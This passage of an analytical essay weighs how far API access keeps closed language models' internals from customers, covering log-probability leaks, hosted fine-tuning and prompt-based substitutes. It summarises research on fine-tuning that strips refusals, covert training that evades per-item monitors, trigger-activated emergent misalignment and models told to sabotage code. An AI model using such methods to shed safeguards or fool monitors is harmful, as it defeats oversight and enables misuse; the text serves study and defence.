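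Removing logit bias is a stronger defence, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover complete outputs without it. But removing it would also hurt developers with legitimate uses for the setting. Carlini and colleagues proposed a compromise in which customers could ban tokens but not adjust them. That would stop the attack in their paper, but Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues have since pointed out that a ban list implicitly exposes token rankings. Providers could instead add noise to the logits, which would make them somewhat less useful, or pad the last layer with fake dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used padding to make GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions. A new architecture without the bottleneck would solve the problem completely, but only for future models.

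### Who still returns log-probabilities

Providers have since gone beyond the changes of March 2024, but not consistently. In July 2025, sixteen months after the attack became public, Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, with the tutorial by Dong. It then removed them from newer models. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that log-probability requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and now returned an error. Another said that they had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too, although J_Kvt later found them working on 2.5 Flash. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* describes a newer Google interface whose settings omit log-probabilities.

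OpenAI restricts log-probabilities according to whether a model reasons. According to a user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, none of its reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, has returned them. Zhang and colleagues write that no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic exposes them. That seems slightly too strong, because a developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* who had turned reasoning off received 20 log-probabilities from GPT-5.4, though the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed. The GPT-6 family fits this pattern, with log-probabilities apparently available only on the cheaper models that can run without reasoning.

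Log-probabilities are still fairly common elsewhere. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a survey of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Of the 710 model endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Microsoft's Azure and Fireworks AI gave five per token, xAI gave eight, and the others gave 20. Many models on OpenRouter have published weights, so their log-probabilities can't reveal anything that isn't already public.

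Twenty log-probabilities are enough to infer a number format, but the last-layer methods need thousands of values per answer, and no published method makes up the difference without logit bias. None of the methods described here recovers any weights from an interface that returns only text. For the strongest models, P3 is therefore stronger now than it was in 2023, though this depends on settings that providers change often, sometimes without announcing it. Carlini and colleagues also warned that other controls, such as an unrestricted temperature setting, might leak the same information, and that hiding logits completely could be difficult while customers keep asking for them.

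## Changing weights through a fine-tuning API

According to P2, an API keeps customers from seeing or controlling a model's internals. Providers that sell hosted fine-tuning deliberately give up some of that control because businesses will pay for it, so customers can get it without an attack. The barrier argument then depends on how far a customer can change the model before the provider notices, and on what the provider can still do afterwards.

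### How hosted fine-tuning works

The customer first uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer wants. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer can also set the number of passes through the file and the size of each adjustment to the weights, though Google advises using the defaults the first time.

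Some providers then screen the file. OpenAI rejects it if too many of its examples break the company's usage policies, according to *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025).

During training, the provider's software computes the probability that the model gives to each token of the desired answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and adds up the negative logarithms to get the loss:

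$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In Dong's restaurant example, the model gave Neutral a log-probability of −0.0214 and Negative −5.6293. The loss is therefore 0.02 if the customer's file also labels the comment Neutral, and 5.63 if the file labels it Negative. The size of the gradient on the desired label's logit is one minus that label's probability, which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.996 in the second. Training therefore barely changes the weights when the file's label matches the model's prediction, and changes them much more when it doesn't.

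Providers rarely change a whole model for one customer. Google Cloud uses adapter tuning, which changes only a small set of weights. The common low-rank design leaves a large matrix $M$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $U$ and $V$, giving $M + UV$. If $M$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $U$ has eight columns and $V$ has eight rows, the adapter contains 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. The provider can then keep one copy of the base model and add each customer's adapter when that customer sends a request.

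Before releasing a tuned model, some providers, including OpenAI, test whether it still refuses harmful requests. The customer can then send prompts to the model but never receives its weights. Google charges 1.5 times the normal price for running tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards. Customers usually also see training metrics, which can leak information about the model.

Other services give customers more control over training. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which the customer supplies a reward function instead of example answers. The function scores whatever the model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, gives customers even more control. Its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a training service in which customers write their own training code, including the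 loss, and the company supplies the machines.

### How this compares with holding the weights

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the loss? | Usually the provider, though some services accept the customer's own rewards or loss | The holder |
| Who can read the trained weights? | The provider | The holder |
| Who can filter the model's answers? | The provider | Only the holder |
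| Who can withdraw the model? | The provider, at any time | Nobody |

Hosted fine-tuning supplies one of the five things people want internals for, retraining, and little of the other four. A customer can't read activations, use gradients to search for prompts or run the model unmonitored. They can change the model's behaviour in ways that resemble steering, but only through examples or rewards, and they can't see which weights change.

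Retraining is also what someone needs most to remove a model's refusals. Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, usually late in training, and the model keeps most of what it knew before. Further training can therefore undo the refusals without having to teach the model anything dangerous. Similarly, Davies and colleagues suggest that their tuned models learned quickly because the models had already computed the answers and only had to learn a new way to express them.

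### What attackers have achieved

The first demonstrations came soon after OpenAI began selling fine-tuning for its chat models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a later paper on repairing tuned models, puts the cost of doing this at under $0.20. Zhan and colleagues reported a similar result for a stronger model in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train models to be helpful and refuse harmful requests.

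These results are now mostly of historical interest, because providers have since added screening and retired the models. But Qi and colleagues' finding that training on ordinary, harmless data could also weaken a model's refusals still matters. It meant that some honest customers were damaging the safeguards by accident.

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, tested whether the newer defences worked. They attacked nine models:

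- GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, through OpenAI's API
- Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through Google's Vertex AI
- Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, through Amazon's Bedrock service

These were the most powerful models that the three developers let customers fine-tune at the time. To save money, the researchers ran only some of their tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI and Amazon screened training data, but Vertex AI did not.

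Murphy and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 60 forbidden requests in six categories. Another language model grades each answer on whether it refuses and on how specific and convincing it is. The final score runs from zero, for a useless answer, to one, for an answer as useful as possible to the person asking. The score includes quality because some attacks get a model to comply but make its answers rambling or vague.

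The strongest version of their attack scored 0.8 or more and came close to the maximum on every model. The researchers also tried several well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, on models they had not tuned. Those scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others. A tuning job on the closed models cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

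They also checked whether the attack made the models less capable, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 scored about as well as before. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower, but it did so after every kind of tuning they tried.

This is strong evidence that the screening OpenAI and Amazon used at the time could not protect a model's refusals, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the resulting models were. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to direct, specific answers without establishing whether their instructions would work. MMLU measures general knowledge, which is only a rough guide to whether a model can help with a serious crime. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that they tested question answering but not agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They also think newer models may be more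 vulnerable than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much easier to corrupt than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but a handful of models can't establish a trend.

### Narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways the customer didn't intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave answers they classed as misaligned about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

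The effect seemed to depend on the user's reason for wanting the code as well as the code itself. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that behaved badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt and seemed normal otherwise.

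For P2, this means a training file's subject is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour it will change. A provider that searches uploaded files for dangerous topics could approve one that alters the model's answers on everything else. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) makes the same objection to relying on filters, which miss data that isn't openly harmful but still moves a model away from its safety training. The customer has less precise control than someone editing weights directly, but can still change the model substantially.

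### The limit of judging one item at a time

Murphy and colleagues defeated particular screening systems, and providers could respond by building better ones. Davies and colleagues argue that no improvement will be enough if the system is what they call pointwise, meaning that it judges each training example or conversation separately. They believe such checks are among the most common defences.

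Their argument starts from the fact that a pointwise monitor, which judges each exchange separately, must give the same verdict on identical exchanges from an honest customer and an attacker. An attacker who uses only exchanges that honest customers might also produce can therefore escape detection, unless the provider is willing to flag honest customers too. The harmful information lies in a pattern across the exchanges, which a monitor can't detect by examining each one separately.

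Davies and colleagues say the argument needs two assumptions. The provider must allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate or classify it. The model's ordinary answers must also vary, in wording or in content, so that the variation can carry a message.

They tested the argument on GPT-4o with multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives and copyright violation. OpenAI's screening accepted their training files. On questions held back from training, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 98.4% of the time for explosives and every time for copyright.

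The researchers then added two monitors of their own, which used OpenAI's o1-mini to look for policy violations and for anything suspicious. Even with every blocked answer counted as a failure, their two attacks scored between 82% and 100%. Two covert attacks that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 fell to between 16% and 34% under the same monitors.

The first assumption is hard for a general-purpose provider to remove. Moderators, translators and researchers have good reasons to show a model harmful text, and under OpenAI's published rules at the time, its models were supposed to help with such requests. Stricter rules for training files would not be enough on their own. When Davies and colleagues left harmful text out of the training data, their tuned models still scored between 69% and 98% without monitoring. The assumption is easier to remove for a customer with one narrow job.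 A company that tunes a model to route parcels has no need to ask it about explosives, so the provider could block all such questions.

Providers could weaken the second assumption by making the model's answers more uniform, for example by allowing only fixed labels in a classification task. This would remove differences in wording, but it wouldn't help where several answers are equally good. Customers who want a model to write prose probably wouldn't accept it.

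The argument also depends on the monitor having no memory. A provider seems to have the most room to respond here, because it can see every file and conversation from an account.

 

Davies and colleagues make no claim about systems that compare many items at once. They found that GPT-4o mini could learn a more varied version of their code, which should make patterns harder to spot, but they didn't test it against a detector that looks for patterns. Such a detector would have a lot of data to work with, since Google Cloud accepted training files of up to ten million text examples in December 2025.

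The experiments also covered only multiple-choice questions. An answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, while a useful set of instructions contains thousands. Davies and colleagues expect the result to extend to longer answers but left testing this to others. They also say that more practical attacks exist.

### What providers can do about it

Vetting customers reduces the number of people who can try. A provider could restrict fine-tuning the way OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to some of their models in June 2026. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the US government had approved, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). However, vetting would not prevent the accidental damage that Qi and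 colleagues found, and a criminal might take over an approved customer's account.

Testing the model after training measures what it does, so the provider doesn't have to interpret the file. This works well when the damage is general, but badly when the model misbehaves only in circumstances the tester doesn't think to try, as with Betley and colleagues' trigger. Similarly, a model that had learned to pass on answers covertly might refuse every forbidden question a tester asked openly.

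Researchers have also tried to make the base model harder to corrupt. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines a method that makes the model's internal representations more stable with one that weakens its response to harmful gradients. The provider applies both before any customer uploads data, so the customer's side of the service stays the same. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that some earlier defences failed after as few as five passes through the training data, while its own method held for 50. Such a defence is more useful on a hosted service, where the provider can limit the number of passes, than on a model whose weights anyone can download. *Safety at One Shot* describes a persistent trade-off between safety, usefulness and efficiency in this line of research. Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown any such safeguard to be robust.

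Filters on the tuned model's answers have an advantage over the other defences because they run as a separate program on the provider's machines, which a customer cannot change by retraining the model. Murphy and colleagues' models still returned harmful answers while running on the providers' own services, so the filters there at the time were either absent or too weak. But a competent filter should recognise most of those answers. Davies and colleagues point out that the older attacks, including Qi and colleagues', do not escape monitoring of the tuned model's conversations.

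An attacker facing good filters therefore has to choose between openly harmful answers, which are detailed but easy to recognise, and covert answers like those Davies and colleagues obtained, which are hard to recognise but contain very little. Halawi and colleagues' attacks could carry longer messages, but the monitors caught most of those attacks. No published result described here combines detailed answers with reliable concealment from a strong monitor, though Davies and colleagues' argument gives no reason to think this is impossible.

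### Whether a tunable model has an "evil twin"

Murphy and colleagues conclude that companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as "simultaneously releasing its evil twin", a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. They apply this to both open models and closed models that customers can fine-tune through an API.

For open models, the claim is almost literally true. Anyone can make the altered copy, keep it and pass it on. With hosted fine-tuning, the provider can still monitor the altered model and shut it down. Each attacker also has to get their own training file past the screening and keep an account open for as long as they want to use the model.

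How much this difference matters depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a hacking campaign lasting weeks needs continued access to the model, which gives the provider many chances to notice. But a single conversation may be enough to get one dangerous piece of information, and the user keeps the answer even if the provider closes their account the next day. For them, a hosted model without working filters is nearly as good as a downloaded one.

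The claim that the twin is "equally capable" also goes beyond the evidence, which is mainly MMLU scores for four OpenAI models. Murphy and colleagues still draw sensible practical advice from it. They want developers to test what a model could do without any safeguards before letting customers tune it, and to show that it could not cause severe harm even then. Some screening mistakes are tolerable if the model passes that test, but otherwise the developer is relying on vetting and filters to work nearly every time.

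### Which models customers can tune today

Among the leading developers, Google offers the most recent models for tuning, though it was slow to do so. In April 2026, a customer whose service ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked in the thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* what to do when that model shut down in June, since none of its successors could replace it. Another customer, in the June thread *Allowlist request*, understood that Google was restricting tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to selected projects. By July, Google was using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example in its tuning instructions. In August, its reinforcement learning service supported Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, both from its faster and cheaper range, but no Pro model.

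OpenAI never extended its public fine-tuning service to its newest models. An April reply in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) said that the GPT-5 family was not on the list of tunable models. According to a user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, only versions of GPT-4.1 could still be tuned, plus o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the removal date for the tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. The remaining customers can start new tuning jobs until 6 January, so a model tuned on the last day would be usable for about a week.

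OpenAI's reasons may have little to do with attacks. Tessl, a software company, covered the withdrawal under the heading "Frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning", which suggests a commercial decision. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, still offers some fine-tuning. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, posted in February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) said that current customers could keep training those two models.

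Anthropic appears to have no tunable model left. Tuning for Claude 3 Haiku became generally available in November 2024 on Amazon Bedrock, which AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described as the only fully managed way to tune any Claude model. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed it as the only tunable Claude model, alongside Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama. That entry was out of date, because AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Claude 3 Haiku became a legacy model on 10 March in the only region that offered tuning, which ruled out new jobs. Amazon withdrew the model there on 10 September.

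Customers can still tune very large models elsewhere. In December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab announced that it had opened its Tinker service to everyone and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. But the model's developer, Moonshot AI, had already published the weights, so tuning it through an API reveals nothing about P2.

P2 holds for ordinary customers of GPT-6 and the current Claude models, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells them control over the weights. It is doubtful for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newest Google model that Murphy and colleagues attacked was Gemini 2.0 Flash, when Vertex AI did not screen training data. Their results therefore don't show how well Google protects the models it lets customers tune now.

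## Reaching the same ends without internal access

Suppose two museums use the same language model to write exhibit labels for young children. The first museum has the model's weights. Its engineers steer the model's activations towards simpler wording and train a detector that reads the activations and flags labels that probably contain mistakes. The second museum has only API access. Its staff put a paragraph of instructions at the top of every request, then ask the model follow-up questions about each label to decide which ones to check. If both museums end up with equally good labels and equally good warnings about mistakes, then withholding the weights did not keep the second museum from achieving either goal.

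It stopped the second museum from accessing the activations, which the museum had no interest in doing. It also kept the museum dependent on a provider that can read its requests or close its account. That dependence may be very valuable to the provider, but P4 is the claim that no other route reaches the same ends, and the second museum has found one.

A substitute achieves the same end as an internal intervention from outside the model, and it needn't reveal anything about the internals. The second museum got everything it wanted without learning any weights. Researchers who recovered a model's last layer in 2024 learned millions of weights but could do very little with them. Whether something is a substitute also depends on the user's purpose. An instruction to write simply can replace steering for a museum, but not for a scientist who steers the model to find out which part of it controls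 vocabulary.

### Steering and prompting

In the simplest kind of steering, called difference-in-means, a researcher runs the model on some texts that express a concept and some that don't, then averages the activations at one layer for each group. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a vector $w$ that points from activations without the concept towards activations with it. While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activations $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha w$, where a larger $\alpha$ steers more strongly towards the concept.

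*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of steering with prompting, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ten ordinary instructions. The steering methods could learn from 144 example texts per concept, and the researchers chose the best steering strength on five of the instructions before scoring the other five. For prompting, a second language model wrote a short prompt about the concept, which the researchers put before each instruction.

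A language model then graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), addressed the instruction ($r$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

A fluent, relevant answer scores 1.5 if it only partly expresses the concept and zero if it leaves the concept out.

Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues designed, averaged 0.543, and difference-in-means averaged 0.239. Steering with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, scored 0.165. Even training low-rank adapters on the examples did worse than prompting, at 0.615. Prompting's score rose with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one.

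Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, remark that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. This is a reasonable objection to AxBench as a test of steering, but it doesn't help P4, because API customers benefit from the same training. Jørgensen and Hansen also showed that sparse autoencoders do much better when their features are labelled more carefully, coming close to the adapters' score but staying behind prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench because its concepts are often very narrow and aren't organised by subject.

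Steering has since caught up with prompting on AxBench. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) observed that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same push at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's pattern, and it scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma, against 1.075 for prompting. On a test of formatting instructions, the same model followed them 85.7% of the time with prompting alone, at most 71.9% with steering alone, and 93.1% with both. This last result is probably the best argument here for access to internals, because someone who has the weights can use both methods.

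In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and more. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall. Prompting also carried over better to other languages. When the smaller Gemma received instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, prompting kept all of its benefit, Heyman and Vandeputte's method kept 92%, and difference-in-means kept 46%.

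*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a steering method that scores lower than prompting on AxBench but higher on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, on all three models it covers. All these comparisons use small open models, because only developers can steer the activations of commercial ones. Still, for a customer who wants a particular topic or tone, a prompt seems to work as well as access to the activations, and it is much easier to use.

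This holds only for requests that the model doesn't refuse. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a single direction in a chat model's activations can switch its refusals on or off. A customer can't count on a prompt to do the same, so prompting is at best a partial substitute for steering a model against its training.

Mishra and colleagues also prove that a prompt almost never puts a model into the same internal state as steering does. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so prompts can reach only scattered points in the continuous space of possible activations. Similarly, adding 0.37 to a whole number never gives another whole number. The proof covers steering vectors computed from the model's own activations, as in difference-in-means. It also covers a vector chosen to force a match at one token, because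 the prompted and steered runs almost surely diverge at the next.

The theorem is about exact equality between internal states. It doesn't conflict with AxBench, because two different states can still produce the same sentence. Mishra and colleagues sometimes write as though they had shown that no prompt produces the steered *behaviour*, which goes further than the proof. But they are right to warn that a researcher who gets an open model to misbehave by steering it has not shown that an API customer could do the same with text.

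### Tuning a model by proxy

A better prompt can sometimes give customers the results they wanted from retraining a model. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes GEPA, a program that uses a language model to read records of earlier attempts at a task and revise the prompt based on them. GEPA has reportedly rivalled reinforcement learning with far fewer samples.

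Prompting cannot always replace changing a model's weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for some transformers (the architecture behind language models), changing the weights can make the model memorise datasets that no prompt can, even a prompt of unlimited length made of freely adjustable numbers. Text prompts are more restricted still. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some sets of questions, there are always answers that no text prompt of practical length can get from a model with fixed weights, and that finding the best prompt is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and a museum that wants simpler labels is unlikely to run into them.

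Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, found a way to get much of the effect of tuning a large model without changing it. They take a small open model, tune that instead, and apply the difference that tuning made to the large model's output. If $s_M$ stands for the large model's logits, $s_{M^+}$ for the small tuned model's and $s_{M^-}$ for the small untuned model's, the probabilities for the next token are:

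$$p = \text{softmax}\left(s_M + s_{M^+} - s_{M^-}\right)$$

Suppose the museum has tuned a small model on its old children's labels, and the next label begins "Tyrannosaurus ate". To keep things short, let there be only three possible next tokens, with these made-up logits:

| Next token | Large model | Small, tuned | Small, untuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flesh | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| meat | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
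| plants | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The large model alone would write "flesh" 73% of the time and "meat" 27%. The combination writes "meat", which fits the museum's style, 95% of the time. The small tuned model also favors "meat", but it is less accurate about dinosaurs and would write "plants" 11% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the combination. Tuning didn't change the small model's score for "plants", so that score cancels out in the subtraction and the combination keeps the large model's score.

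Liu and colleagues tested this on Meta's open Llama 2 models, where they could compare the result with real tuning. They used models with seven billion parameters to guide one with 70 billion. Across five measures of general chat tuning, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and its properly tuned version. The average hides a lot of variation:

| Test | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned | Share of gap closed |
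|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
| Mathematical word problems | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| Trivia, after tuning on trivia | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| Python functions, after tuning on code | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |

The method worked well on tasks where tuning mostly changes how a model presents what it already knows, but much less well on mathematics and programming. For code, combining the large model with the small tuned model usually did no better than using the small tuned model alone, so a customer would usually have had no reason to pay for the large one.

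Proxy-tuning also requires an API that returns a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step, which works as well as the logits in the formula. The API must also let the customer choose each token and continue from there. When Liu and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it returned only five log-probabilities and always started a fresh answer, so they could use the method only on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. On about 3,500 questions about recent news, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. Even this small gain came under favourable conditions, because they had trained the small model on articles they retrieved for those same questions.

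Later researchers relaxed some of the requirements. Liu and colleagues needed all three models to share a vocabulary, but *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) shows how to combine models that don't. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) applies a related method to Qwen-Plus, a commercial model, using its top five log-probabilities. Both methods still depend on log-probabilities, which most leading models no longer return.

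These results may also overstate what an API customer would gain, because most of the experiments start from raw models with no chat training, which have a lot of room to improve. Companies sell models that they have already tuned heavily, and Liu and colleagues tested only one of these, GPT-3.5. For an API customer today, proxy-tuning is a partial substitute at best, and it isn't available for models that return only text.

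### Searching for inputs on another model

An API customer can't compute gradients on the provider's model but can compute them on an open one. Models trained on similar text may share weaknesses, so an adversarial input that works on one sometimes works on another. Zou and colleagues made this well known in 2023 by reporting that inputs found on open models could get past the safeguards of some closed ones.

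Later measurements suggest the effect is real but unreliable. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports success rates of up to 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested five somewhat newer closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that success depended heavily on both the open model the inputs came from and the closed model they were used on. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that inputs could transfer better in one direction than the other, even between two open models.

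Close similarity between models doesn't guarantee success either. *Snare* (2026) compared open models with copies that carried a small protective adapter, and almost nothing that worked on one version worked on the other. The adapter was designed to frustrate such searches, so an ordinary update might not have the same effect. But the result suggests that a provider can gain some protection by changing a model in ways outsiders can't see.

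None of these studies covers the current flagship models, so they don't establish current success rates. They do show why the substitute is more useful to an attacker than to an auditor. An attacker may need only one input that works, while an auditor who sees a thousand inputs found using other models fail has learned little about the inputs that a search on the model itself would have found.

### Asking questions instead of reading activations

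Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, had a model answer a question, then asked it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. They then trained a simple linear model, using questions with known answers, to weigh these probabilities and predict whether the original answer was correct.

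They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The method reached 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4o mini on mathematical word problems, and 0.68 and 0.79, respectively, on programming problems. It therefore ranked roughly a quarter of such pairs wrongly, but most of the other black-box methods they tried were close to guessing.

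Because Llama 3 is an open model, Sam and colleagues could also compare their method with predictors that read the model's hidden vector. Their method, which uses follow-up questions, often did as well or better, and it was more reliable on new material. When trained on one set of questions and tested on another, it scored 0.90, while the predictor that read the hidden vector fell to 0.49. That predictor was fairly basic, though, and someone with the weights could build a better one or ask the follow-up questions as well.

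This substitute has survived the disappearance of log-probabilities. A customer who can't see the probability of "yes" can ask the same question many times and count. For GPT-3.5, Sam and colleagues found that this cost less than 0.02 of AUROC. They also prove that with $n$ training examples and $k$ repetitions of each question, the error in the predictor's weights shrinks like

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}$$

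so a customer with more training examples also needs more repetitions. The method therefore costs many extra requests, but they can all run at once.

The same questions could reveal hidden instructions. When a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) directed GPT-4o mini to slip bugs into its code, the predictor distinguished the sabotaged version from the normal one every time. For GPT-3.5, it was right 99% of the time. However, the predictor had been trained on examples of both versions, which differed only in their instructions. A model that had *learned* to mislead people might also give misleading answers to the follow-up questions.

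The method's main limitation is that it predicts mistakes without explaining them. Sam and colleagues say they treat the answers as abstract inputs, not as an account of what the model is doing. Predicting mistakes therefore doesn't require access to the activations, but explaining them does.

### What outsiders still can't do

Explaining a model usually means experimenting on its parts. A researcher who suspects that one component handles dates can switch it off and see whether the model starts getting dates wrong. An API customer can change only the input, which alters activations throughout the model, so they cannot change one component while keeping the rest fixed.

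Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar point about steering. A feature may seem to stand for baseball only because of a quirk in the texts the researcher used. Turning the feature up and seeing whether the model starts to write about baseball is a causal test that a prompt about baseball can't replace. They call steering "controlled damage", which makes it useful for learning how a model works but poorly suited to running a product.

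Unmonitored use of the original model has no substitute, because every query to it passes through the provider's machines. A customer can privately run only some other model, perhaps even one trained on the original's answers. Prompts and follow-up questions can stand in for access to the weights, but the provider can still see them. When a customer uses an open model to search for inputs, however, the provider sees nothing until the customer tries the results on the original.

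| Intervention and its purpose | Outside means | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards an ordinary topic or tone | Prompting | Full |
| Steering against trained refusals | Prompting, which the model may resist | Partial |
| Tuning weights for a style or task | Better prompts, or proxy-tuning where the API returns enough log-probabilities | Partial |
| Searching for inputs by gradient | Inputs found on open models | Partial |
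| Reading activations to predict mistakes | Follow-up questions | Partial |
| Removing internal components | None | No known substitute |
| Testing causally how a mechanism works | None | No known substitute |
| Using the original model unmonitored | None | No known substitute |

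## What a model trained on another model's answers inherits

A customer who relies on prompts or follow-up questions still needs the provider's machines. Distillation can remove that dependence by giving the customer their own student model, with weights they can inspect and change. Whether this refutes P4 depends on how much of the teacher the student inherits, and on whether the customer wanted the teacher's abilities or access to the teacher itself.

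### Learning from probabilities and from text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used distillation to compress large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They pointed out that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. For a picture of a BMW, an image classifier will usually give "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still a far higher one than it gives "carrot". A student model that learns from all the probabilities learns which things the teacher model treats as alike.

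For a language model, let $p_{t,i}$ be the probability that the teacher gives to candidate token $i$ at position $t$, and let $q_{t,i}$ be the student's. Training reduces the loss

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_t \sum_i p_{t,i} \log q_{t,i}$$

An API that returns only text doesn't supply $p$. The student then has to learn from the tokens $\hat{y}$ that the teacher actually wrote in answer to the prompt $x$:

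$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

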